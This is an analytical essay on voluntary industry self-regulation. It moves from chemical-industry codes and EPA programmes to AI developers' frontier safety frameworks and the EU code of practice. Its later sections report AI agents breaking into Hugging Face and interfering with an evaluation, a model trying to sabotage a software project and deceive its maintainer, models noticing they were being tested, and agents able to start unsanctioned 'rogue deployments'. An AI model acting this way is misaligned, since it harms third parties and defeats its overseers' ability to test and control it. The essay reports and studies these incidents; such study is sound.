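In an invented example, membership of a scheme is worth $2 million to a clean firm and $5 million to a dirty one, which has more use for the protection it offers. Fees are $1 million. Following the code properly would cost the clean firm another $0.5 million and the dirty firm another $6 million.

If nobody checks, the dirty firm joins, ignores the code and gains $4 million. If the association expels firms it catches, the dirty firm risks losing the benefits of membership. When expulsion is private and costs it nothing else, the firm stays out only if the chance of being caught is above 80%. When expulsion makes the news and does $8 million of damage to the firm's reputation, a 31% chance is enough to keep it out. The clean firm joins in every case.

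The chemical association made its threat about as weak as this model allows. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how it increased the pressure on members in stages. In 1996 it gave members until the end of 1999 to put every practice in place, and began reporting lagging companies by name to a board committee. From 1998 it required each member to publish at least one performance goal. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code, but to show the ranking only to members. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. Resigning quietly is much less painful than being expelled, and the association could still say that it had never expelled anyone.

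The best test of whether expulsion matters is Lenox and Nash's 2003 comparison of four trade association programmes, which covers more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. According to Lenox's summary in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (2003), more polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms were more likely to join another. Only the programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members who broke the rules.

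The model would predict this, but Lenox rightly presents the explanation as speculation. The sample has thousands of firms but only four programmes, and the programmes differ in much besides expulsion. For example, Nash reports that members of the textile association didn't have to adopt its code, and only about a third did. Those that did tended to supply brands like Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes of conduct, and wanted to stand out from cheaper competitors. A code like that could attract cleaner firms without expelling anyone. Chemical companies, by contrast, mostly sell to other manufacturers and wanted to restore the whole industry's reputation, which gave the dirtiest of them as much reason to take part as the cleanest.

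Causation could also run the other way. An association whose members are mostly clean loses little income by expelling the occasional dirty firm, while one full of dirty firms would lose a large share of its income by expelling them.

### Third-party certification

Responsible Care eventually added outside checks. From 1994, members could ask for a verification visit from a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. According to Nash, the team checked whether a company had a system for meeting the code, such as a written plan for chemical spills in transit, but not whether the system worked.

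By 2002 the research had put the association under some pressure. When Lenox's findings made the news that year, the industry replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, Duke Chronicle, 2002). Independent third-party certification became compulsory for every member in 2005 (*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*). King later wrote that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme (*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business).

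The poor results described above apply to the programme before it required certification, since King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001. The effect of certification is hard to measure because, if the requirement drove careless companies out, the average member would look better even though no plant had changed anything. Selection would have improved, but the pollution would continue outside the programme. A researcher would have to follow the companies that left as well as those that stayed.

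Certification hasn't settled who deserves to be a member, either. SEJ's *Legislators Urge ACC To Expel Flame Retardant Firms* reports that, after certification became compulsory, 21 state legislators urged the association to expel three makers of flame retardants for unethical behaviour. A certifier can confirm that a company has a system for listening to public concerns but can't easily judge whether the company misled people.

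### 33/50: a public target for 17 chemicals

The EPA's 33/50 programme had targets that were much easier to measure. It aimed to cut total releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies that joined pledged their own reductions.

Companies that joined 33/50 got public recognition and, officially, nothing else. According to Resources magazine's *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*, the EPA said it would not go easier on participants when enforcing the law. Nobody could enforce the companies' pledges, though many sent the EPA detailed timetables. But anyone could check the Toxics Release Inventory to see whether a company's releases of the 17 chemicals had gone down.

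In *Why Do Firms Volunteer to Exceed Environmental Regulations?*, Arora and Cason (1996) found that large firms with the greatest toxic releases were the most likely to join 33/50. Such firms may be quite clean for their size, whereas King and Lenox found that Responsible Care's members were dirty even after allowing for size. 33/50 also needed heavy polluters, because it asked for reductions and they had the most to reduce. Having many of them as members would be a failure for a programme that certifies good behaviour, but Arora and Cason took their result as a sign of 33/50's potential.

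They also found no sign of free riding, though it would have been easy. The EPA launched the programme in 1991 but measured progress from 1988, so a company could have joined to take credit for cuts it had already made.

Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, similarly concluded that chemical firms joined for recognition and to avoid the costs of liability and possible future regulation. Innes and Sam (2008) also list green marketing and potential liability among the motives that earlier research had identified. Fear of liability grows with a firm's risk, so it ought to attract the riskier firms. But it also gives them a reason to cut their emissions, because membership alone won't do much to protect a firm from a lawsuit by people who live near its plant and can look up what it releases.

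### How much 33/50 achieved

Imagine a company that released 100 tons of the 17 chemicals in 1988, 75 tons in 1991 and 50 tons in 1995. It can say it met the 50% target, but half of that reduction came before the programme started. If similar companies outside the programme also cut their releases by a third between 1991 and 1995, the programme made no difference at this company, which had pledged a cut it would have made anyway.

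Khanna and Damon compared participants with non-participants in the chemical industry, correcting for the kinds of firm that chose to join. They found that participants cut their releases by more than non-participants, but by less than the programme's goal. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) also found significantly faster reductions among participants. The effect was weaker when they counted participation by company, probably because this included plants that belonged to participating companies but did not take part themselves.

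The choice of chemicals matters at least as much. Two of the 17, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, damage the ozone layer, and federal law was already phasing them out. Suppose a company released 40 tons of these two and 60 tons of the other 15, then cut them to 10 and 55 tons. Its total would have fallen by 35%, but its releases of the 15 chemicals it could have kept using would have fallen by only 8%. Non-participants also had to give up the two ozone-depleting chemicals, so comparing participants with them removes some of the error, but not all of it if the companies that joined used more of those two.

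Adding up tons also treats every chemical as equally dangerous. Under the weights that King and Lenox used for Responsible Care, which come from the EPA's rules on reporting spills, a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. With differences this large, a company can halve its tonnage and still do more harm than before. Companies could also choose whether to reduce releases into air, water or land. About 70% of the releases went into the air, so companies had room to move some of that waste elsewhere.

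Gamper-Rabindran re-evaluated the programme in 2006, checking releases to each medium separately for this kind of shifting. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) count that study among those that found the programme ineffective, along with two by Vidovic and Neha Khanna (not the Madhu Khanna of the 1999 and 2012 studies). Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado also note that both sides of the debate hold their views "with equal conviction".

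The favourable studies correct for who joined, so the effect cannot be dismissed as selection alone. But the estimated benefit of 33/50 depends on which chemicals a study counts and the level at which it measures participation, so the average effect was probably small, and certainly much smaller than the programme's headline target suggests. This matters less for the question of who joins, because 33/50 attracted the large emitters it was aimed at, whatever they did afterwards.

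### Performance Track: rewards for good plants

The EPA started the National Environmental Performance Track in 2000 to identify and reward the best plants, and came to call it its "flagship". The programme admitted 783 facilities over nine years.

Members of Performance Track promised to stay in substantial compliance with the law and to make progress towards environmental goals that went beyond it. They chose the goals themselves. The rewards were more valuable than anything 33/50 offered. According to Coglianese and Nash, the EPA praised members publicly, treated them as a low priority for routine inspections and encouraged the states to do the same. It also cut their paperwork, and some could report less often on minor sources of air pollution or store hazardous waste on site for longer. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe a Mexican programme that goes further, allowing firms certified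 as clean to delay both inspections and possible fines.

Rewarding plants with fewer inspections is risky because the reward is worth much more to operators who expect inspectors to find violations than to those with nothing to hide. A programme that offers it will attract operators with violations to hide unless its entry tests keep them out.

Performance Track had four such tests. A plant needed a working environmental management system, a good record of complying with the law, past improvements and commitments to make more, and a public outreach programme. These are sensible requirements, but a plant could meet three of the four largely with documents and meetings. None required a plant to show that it polluted less than similar plants.

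The EPA also admitted plants one at a time, so a company with serious violations at one site could enrol another. The Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, reported in an attack on the programme that Coglianese had criticised this in the Philadelphia Inquirer. Utilities could similarly choose which generating units to opt into the acid rain programme, though they gained allowances rather than a good reputation and fewer inspections.

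### Outgoing plants, not better ones

With support from the EPA, Coglianese and Nash spent several years studying which plants joined Performance Track. They compared members with similar non-members in case studies, and surveyed both groups. They found no evidence that members were top environmental performers. Members differed most from non-members in how much they dealt with government and community groups, so Coglianese and Nash call them "extroverts".

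Selection for outgoing plants is neither adverse nor favourable, because being outgoing has no obvious connection with pollution. Suppose an industry has 1,000 plants, of which 200 are excellent, and that 30% of the excellent plants and 30% of the rest are outgoing. If 30% of outgoing plants and 2% of the others apply, there will be 104 applicants. About 21 of them (20%) will be excellent, the same share as in the whole industry, but 87% will be outgoing. An entry test that turned away half of the ordinary applicants and none of the excellent ones would raise the excellent share to a third, so two-thirds of the "top performers" would still be ordinary.

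The outreach requirement probably made the pattern stronger, because the programme admitted plants for the same trait that led them to apply. Large organisations that favoured such programmes also enrolled many sites at once. When the programme closed, five organisations accounted for 142 of its 547 members. The US Postal Service had the most, with 37 facilities, and a resort company had 28.

Coglianese and Nash did not show that members were worse than other plants. The EPA's Inspector General found in 2007 that some members performed better than average and some didn't, as one would roughly expect if selection had little to do with performance. The programme was still a serious failure, because the agency used membership to decide which plants to inspect less. If members are no cleaner than other plants, inspecting them less means missing more violations, even if no plant changes its behaviour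 after joining.

Performance Track ended in March 2009, early in the Obama administration. The Philadelphia Inquirer had recently published a critical investigation, and the Center for Progressive Reform accused the EPA of rewarding companies "on the basis that they demand to be rewarded". The EPA had claimed for years that the programme's members were the nation's best, but it lacked the evidence to defend the claim. Coglianese and Nash later wrote in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?*, published in The Regulatory Review, that the programme never achieved any demonstrable success.

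### Why some programmes drew worse firms

Responsible Care and 33/50 drew on some of the same chemical companies in the same years, and the same public inventory recorded their emissions, so public data alone doesn't explain the difference between the programmes. A 33/50 pledge concerned the numbers in the inventory, so anybody could check whether a company had kept it. Responsible Care's promises concerned management practices, which the inventory doesn't record. A dirty firm could nominally keep them all, and two academics had to use toxicity weights and a regression to show that members were dirtier than they should have been. King and Lenox argue that a code gives bad firms cover only while outsiders find it hard to judge individual members. If so, publishing data helps most when it measures what companies have promised.

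The benefits of membership matter just as much. Dirty firms value protection from blame and fewer inspections more than clean firms do. Clean firms have more use for a label that attracts customers, provided customers believe it, which may be why the textile code did not need to be compulsory. Responsible Care membership also came with lobbying, so a firm might belong for reasons unrelated to its safety record, and a firm that left over the code would lose the other benefits too.

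Entry tests and expulsion can compensate for a reward that attracts the wrong firms, but they conflict with the organiser's interest in having many members. Coglianese and Nash, in *Government Clubs*, describe this tension between attracting members and setting strict conditions for entry. An agency that wants to announce hundreds of members has a reason to keep its tests easy, much as a trade association has a reason not to expel dues-paying members. So it probably matters who judges the firms. King and Lenox recommend "informed outsiders", meaning people who can find out how individual firms perform and don't depend on them for money.

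Their example of a scheme that worked is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up to improve safety after the Three Mile Island accident. Practically every operator belonged, so the institute can't have worked by attracting the safer ones. Instead, it had the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its own assessment of a member, and in one of those cases the commission ordered a shutdown.

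## Frontier safety frameworks: developers that write their own rules

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it does if it finds them. These frameworks are similar to the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, proposed the idea in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first framework that September.

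### What a framework contains

A framework normally lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each. The developer tests its models against the thresholds during training and before and after release. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer has to add safeguards. If the safeguards aren't good enough, the developer may have to withhold the model or stop developing it.

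The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with Critical capability could open new routes. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

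If a test suggests that a new OpenAI model could help people break into company networks, OpenAI decides whether this counts as High under its framework, chooses the safeguards, and judges whether the remaining risk is small enough. It also wrote the definition of High and designed the test. A framework is therefore an unusually loose management-based rule, because the developer sets the standard as well as the plan for meeting it. A German bank needed a supervisor's approval before its own risk model could affect its capital requirement. Developers have never needed such approval for a framework, although some American states now require the largest developers to publish one.

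### Who signed and who published

Developers made their first joint promises to the White House. On 21 July 2023, according to the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments, including better testing and sharing information about potential harms. Eight more companies signed that September and Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

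At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including some from the first group, signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. Four more companies joined later.

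Of these 20 companies, 12 had published a framework by late 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers on evidence up to June 2026. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had none. Mistral and Z.ai had signed at Seoul, so they were more than a year late. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed.

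Signing was easy and gave outsiders little information, since 40% of the signatories then failed to deliver a full framework. Publishing a framework did separate the companies, but not obviously by how careful they are. A company without one may be careless, or it may train models too weak to reach anybody's thresholds. Nationality also matters, since three of the six companies on METR's list are Chinese and none of the 12 that published is. The Future of Life Institute criticises Z.ai for leaving extreme risks to government guidance. That is a poor safety strategy, but a cautious company might adopt it as readily as a reckless one.

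### When a developer has to stop

The table compares the five frameworks on their conditions for stopping, the part of a framework most likely to cost a developer money. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the Future of Life Institute and its reviewers, who are severe critics.

| Developer | What can halt a model | Who decides | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company will consider a pause, depending partly on what competitors do | Anthropic, with a Responsible Scaling Officer accountable for the policy | Dropped its promise to pause alone, and added outside review |
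| OpenAI | Inadequate safeguards block release at High capability, and the requirement extends to development at Critical | Leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group and with oversight from a board committee | Can relax requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Earlier pause commitments no longer have much effect | Unclear whether anybody can overrule executives | Added manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models |
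| Meta | Thresholds that it does not disclose, with a weaker pause commitment than before | The board has no stated power over deployment | Added detail on how harm could occur, and provisions on loss of control |
| xAI | Thresholds, but no procedure that connects them to release | No defined decision-maker | Published a fuller framework |

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's safety framework, the company would pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported that an executive thought unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Earlier versions had already allowed Anthropic to revise its promises if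 other developers didn't make similar ones. The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 3.4 (2026), has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

OpenAI had loosened its framework a year earlier. It had previously said it would not release a model with more than "medium" risk. According to Fortune (2025), it would now consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate precautions, and even a critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. It also moved political manipulation out of the framework and into its terms of service. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its framework, so the two developers reached opposite conclusions about whether it belonged there.

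Anthropic makes a serious argument that if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, people will use the others' models. But an exception for competitors' behaviour makes each promise depend on the least careful developer. If a developer will keep its strictest safeguards only if all four of its rivals keep theirs, and each rival independently has an 80% chance of doing so, there is only a 41% chance that the promise applies. A company that stays outside the regime, or joins and ignores it, loosens the rules for everyone else. None of the earlier voluntary schemes had quite this problem. For example, a chemical company's duties under Responsible Care did not lapse when a competitor polluted.

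Not every revision weakened a framework. Anthropic also introduced regular risk reports and outside reviews of them, and Anthropic (2026) says the new version is partly meant to make its decisions more transparent. The Future of Life Institute still gave Anthropic the highest grade for frameworks, a B-. On balance, the five developers now disclose more about how they assess risk, but they promise less about how they will respond to bad results.

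### Scores for keeping promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on their public behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero here could mean that a company protects its weights badly, or that it keeps its methods secret from outsiders, including potential thieves. Like the German bank data, the study covers only companies that joined, so it can't show whether signatories were more careful than companies that never signed. It does show that signing did not ensure compliance.

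*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed each of the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores are useful for comparing documents, but a company can score well and still not follow its framework.

The *AI Safety Index* has broader coverage. Seven experts graded nine developers in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and a survey of the companies. They averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

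| Developer | Has a framework | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade for frameworks | Grade for current harms | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | C- | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
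| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The four developers with the highest overall scores all have frameworks, but treating this as evidence that frameworks are a good sign is partly circular, because having one raises a developer's score. Publishing information raises it too, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor safety from poor transparency. Reviewers could also weight the indicators as they liked.

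The grades for current harms are a somewhat fairer test, since they cover safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and known incidents, and give no direct credit for a framework. On the index's own scale, the five developers with frameworks average 1.48 and the other four average 1.03. The difference favors developers with frameworks but is tiny for a sample of nine. If the same nine grades were assigned to the developers at random, a gap at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. xAI has a framework but got an F, while Z.ai and Alibaba, which have no framework, did better than Meta, which has one.

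Even a clear difference would have been inconclusive. The reviewers knew which company they were grading, so a good impression of its policies might have influenced their view of its products. Performance on today's benchmarks is also weak evidence about the rare catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Anthropic's estimate of its own acceleration

METR's work on Anthropic tests more specifically whether a developer applies its own threshold properly. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build their successors, a developer's capabilities could advance faster than anyone can assess the risks. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives the definition in force since July 2026. Anthropic has crossed the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much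 to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the increase.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

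METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was arguably accurate, but it was misleading, mainly because it left out how close the figure was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was about it. This was a much milder failing than the German banks' underestimates of default.

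The measurement leaves room for judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most evaluators concluded that recent progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. With a threshold of two, a developer could probably defend a claim that it had crossed the threshold or a claim that it had not. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company had also changed this threshold since its previous risk report.

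By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

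Outsiders can check only part of this. METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not request or receive access to the unreleased models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers accelerate. That may well be true, but a developer that wanted to hide a problem would give the same reason. METR was at least free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

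Other reviews had different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. For an evaluation of the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted the summary and Anthropic could then edit it. A reader who knows only that METR reviewed something can't tell how much freedom METR had.

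Still, outside review seems to have changed what Anthropic published. METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the February risk report and expected Anthropic to revise the public text in line with its updated review.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. That month, according to OpenAI, five agents interfered with an evaluation on the company's research computers.

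California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court may have to decide whether OpenAI took enough care, which OpenAI's framework otherwise leaves to the company itself.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 also misbehaved that July. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, it tried to harm a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were being tested, so the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

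OpenAI and Anthropic had received the two highest grades for their frameworks, but the incidents don't show that a good framework is a warning sign. Outsiders may hear more about these companies, and there are at least two other explanations. The companies train some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when they misbehave. Both of the main incidents also happened during evaluations, and a developer that tests more gives its models more chances to misbehave in a test. The institute had deliberately switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards, so that incident is weak evidence of how often the model would do such a thing after release.

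The incidents show that serious failures can happen despite a framework, but not whether OpenAI and Anthropic would have had more of them without one. Finding out would require comparing them with a company that has similar models and no framework, and there is no such company among the leading American developers.

### Why open developers can look worse

A developer that gives outsiders access will have more of its failures exposed. Suppose one developer has four serious incidents a year and the public learns of 75% of them, while another has 12 and the public learns of 10%. The public hears of three incidents a year at the first and about one at the second, so the first looks more than twice as dangerous even though the second has three times as many incidents.

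Several of the criticisms above came to light in this way. METR could compare Anthropic's public and private statements about acceleration only because Anthropic showed it the private ones. No one has made the same comparison for xAI, so nobody outside xAI knows whether its statements would look better or worse. Anthropic also disclosed in its August risk report that it had found a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it had failed to notice for 11 months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

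OpenAI had a similar experience with the *AI Safety Index*. It was the only company to explain how its external tests relate to its internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers reasonably criticised this. The other eight companies did not explain their practices, which may be the same or worse.

Developers also choose whether to admit evaluators. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge. The finding is alarming, but it covers only the four companies that took part and is not evidence that other companies are safer.

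A developer's openness can't explain every known failure. The victim of the break-in at Hugging Face was outside OpenAI and could have reported it whatever OpenAI did. Such incidents are better evidence for comparing developers than failures known only from a company's own reports, although there are too few of them for statistics. A company can also be selectively open, letting evaluators in but redacting what they find.

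If regulators and courts treat each disclosed failure as proof of carelessness, developers will have reason to let in fewer evaluators and write shorter reports. But if regulators ignored disclosed failures, companies could excuse a failure just by disclosing it. Compulsory incident reporting, which California now has, helps by making disclosure depend less on a developer's willingness, as the Toxics Release Inventory did for chemical plants.

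### What a promise costs

A promise to pause, like a guarantee, can distinguish safe developers from risky ones if risky developers would lose more by keeping it. A hypothetical example shows how the freedom to revise the promise can stop it from doing so.

Suppose that a developer earns $100 million in goodwill by committing to pause if it reaches a threshold without adequate safeguards, and that a pause would cost $500 million. A safe developer has a 5% chance of having to pause, and a risky one has a 40% chance, so their expected costs are $25 million and $200 million. Only the safe developer makes the commitment, so outsiders can use it to tell the two apart.

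If either developer can rewrite its framework when the time comes, at a cost of $50 million in embarrassment, the expected costs drop to $2.5 million and $20 million, and both developers make the promise. With these numbers, breaking the promise would have to cost at least $250 million to deter the risky developer from making it.

Developers have used their freedom to revise. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February to July 2026. Many of those changes may be minor. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policies, found that a July update to OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework changed a single reference. But Anthropic's decision to drop a commitment to pause was significant, and it hurt the company's reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling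 Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had broken its word, and that some concluded such promises from any developer were worthless. If so, the decision also hurt Anthropic's competitors, much as one chemical company's accident damaged the whole industry. Anthropic's overall grade in the *AI Safety Index* stayed at C+, so by that measure the damage to the company was small.

Frameworks are easier to defend as fixed claims that outsiders can compare with what a developer does than as proof of good character. GovAI also credits them as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which makes breaking them more expensive, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is far below the $250 million in the example.

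Enforcement of this kind also gives developers a reason to promise only what they can't fail to deliver. The *AI Safety Index* already criticizes thresholds for rarely being quantitative. Anthropic's threshold for research acceleration was an exception, and its specific number, two, allowed METR to challenge the August report. If Anthropic had written "substantially faster" instead, METR would have found it much harder to argue that the company might have crossed the threshold.

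## The EU code of practice: full, partial and refused signature

Developers write their own frontier safety frameworks and largely judge for themselves whether they have followed them. The EU has given them a common text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and a regulator that can check whether they follow it. Signing is optional, but developers must comply with the law behind the code whether or not they sign. They can sign the whole code, sign only some chapters or refuse, and each option has been taken by at least one leading developer.

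### Two ways to meet the same duties

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

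The Act covers models far smaller than those at the frontier. The trade site TechInformed reports that Commission insiders put the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 training operations. The figure in California's SB 53 is a thousand times higher. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The code offers providers a ready-made way to show that they meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that following the code takes less administrative work and gives more legal certainty than other methods. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by "alternative adequate means".

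The code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The safety and security chapter is meant for the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. Other providers may sign it, but the Commission expects them to say which of their models they will apply it to. Most of the companies that have signed the code probably don't train models with systemic risk, so outsiders can learn little about catastrophic risk from their signatures.

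Moving to internal models changed how much capital a German bank had to hold. An AI developer, by contrast, has the same duties under the Act and faces the same maximum fine whether or not it signs the code. Signing mainly affects how it proves compliance, so a risky developer can't escape the law by refusing to sign.

### What the safety chapter requires

The safety chapter is a management-based rule, but parts of it are quite detailed. Commitment 8, for example, covers who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains its three measures:

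- Measure 8.1 requires the developer to define and assign four responsibilities, namely risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The developer must describe the arrangement in its safety framework.
- Measure 8.2 requires it to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.
- Measure 8.3 requires it to promote a healthy risk culture.

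The report focuses on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. Guidance like this makes a management-based rule more prescriptive over time without changing its text.

These measures prescribe how a company organises itself, not how safe its models must be, so a developer could fill all four roles with capable people and still release a dangerous model. The chapter also calls for developers to justify their criteria for deciding that a risk is acceptable. But as Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, developers keep considerable discretion over what counts as an adequate justification.

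Still, some frameworks fall short of the chapter's requirements. xAI, for instance, signed the chapter, which requires clear responsibilities, but its framework names no decision-maker. xAI may have internal arrangements that it doesn't publish, or it may have signed without making the required changes.

### How the AI Office treats each group

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has promised to treat signatories differently. The table is based on the Commission's guidance on signing.

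| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office checks | Whether the provider follows the code | Whether the provider's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Explanation expected | How it follows the code | A report on its measures and why they are enough, for instance a gap analysis against the code |
| Requests for information and for access to models | The usual number | Possibly more, throughout a model's life |
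| Change of mind | Can withdraw at any time | Can sign at any time |

A developer that signs only some chapters gets the easier treatment only for those chapters.

Signing the code and refusing it may differ little in practice. A developer that refuses still has to explain how its own measures satisfy the Act, and the Commission's example of such an explanation is a comparison with the code. The developer could choose another method, but the AI Office will probably judge the explanation with the code in mind.

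Signatories can also influence how the AI Office interprets the code. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, describes a forum for signatories. The office chairs it, and most signatories have joined. Members discuss how to apply the commitments and may comment on guidance documents.

A promise of fewer questions could attract careless companies, as the promise of fewer inspections might have done in the EPA's Performance Track. Whether it does depends on how closely the AI Office checks signatories. Suppose a careful developer already does most of what the safety chapter requires and would spend €5 million a year on the rest, while a careless developer would have to spend €25 million. If either refuses to sign, it spends €10 million a year justifying its measures and answering extra requests, on top of the cost of the measures.

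The careful developer signs, since refusing would only add €10 million to its costs. The careless developer thinks it can persuade the AI Office that a thinner set of measures, costing €8 million, is adequate. Refusing would cost it €18 million, including the extra €10 million, which is less than the €25 million for following the code, so it refuses. But if it could sign, put only the thinner measures in place and expect nobody to object, it would pay €8 million. Both developers would then sign, and the AI Office would ask the careless one fewer questions even though it needs closer scrutiny.

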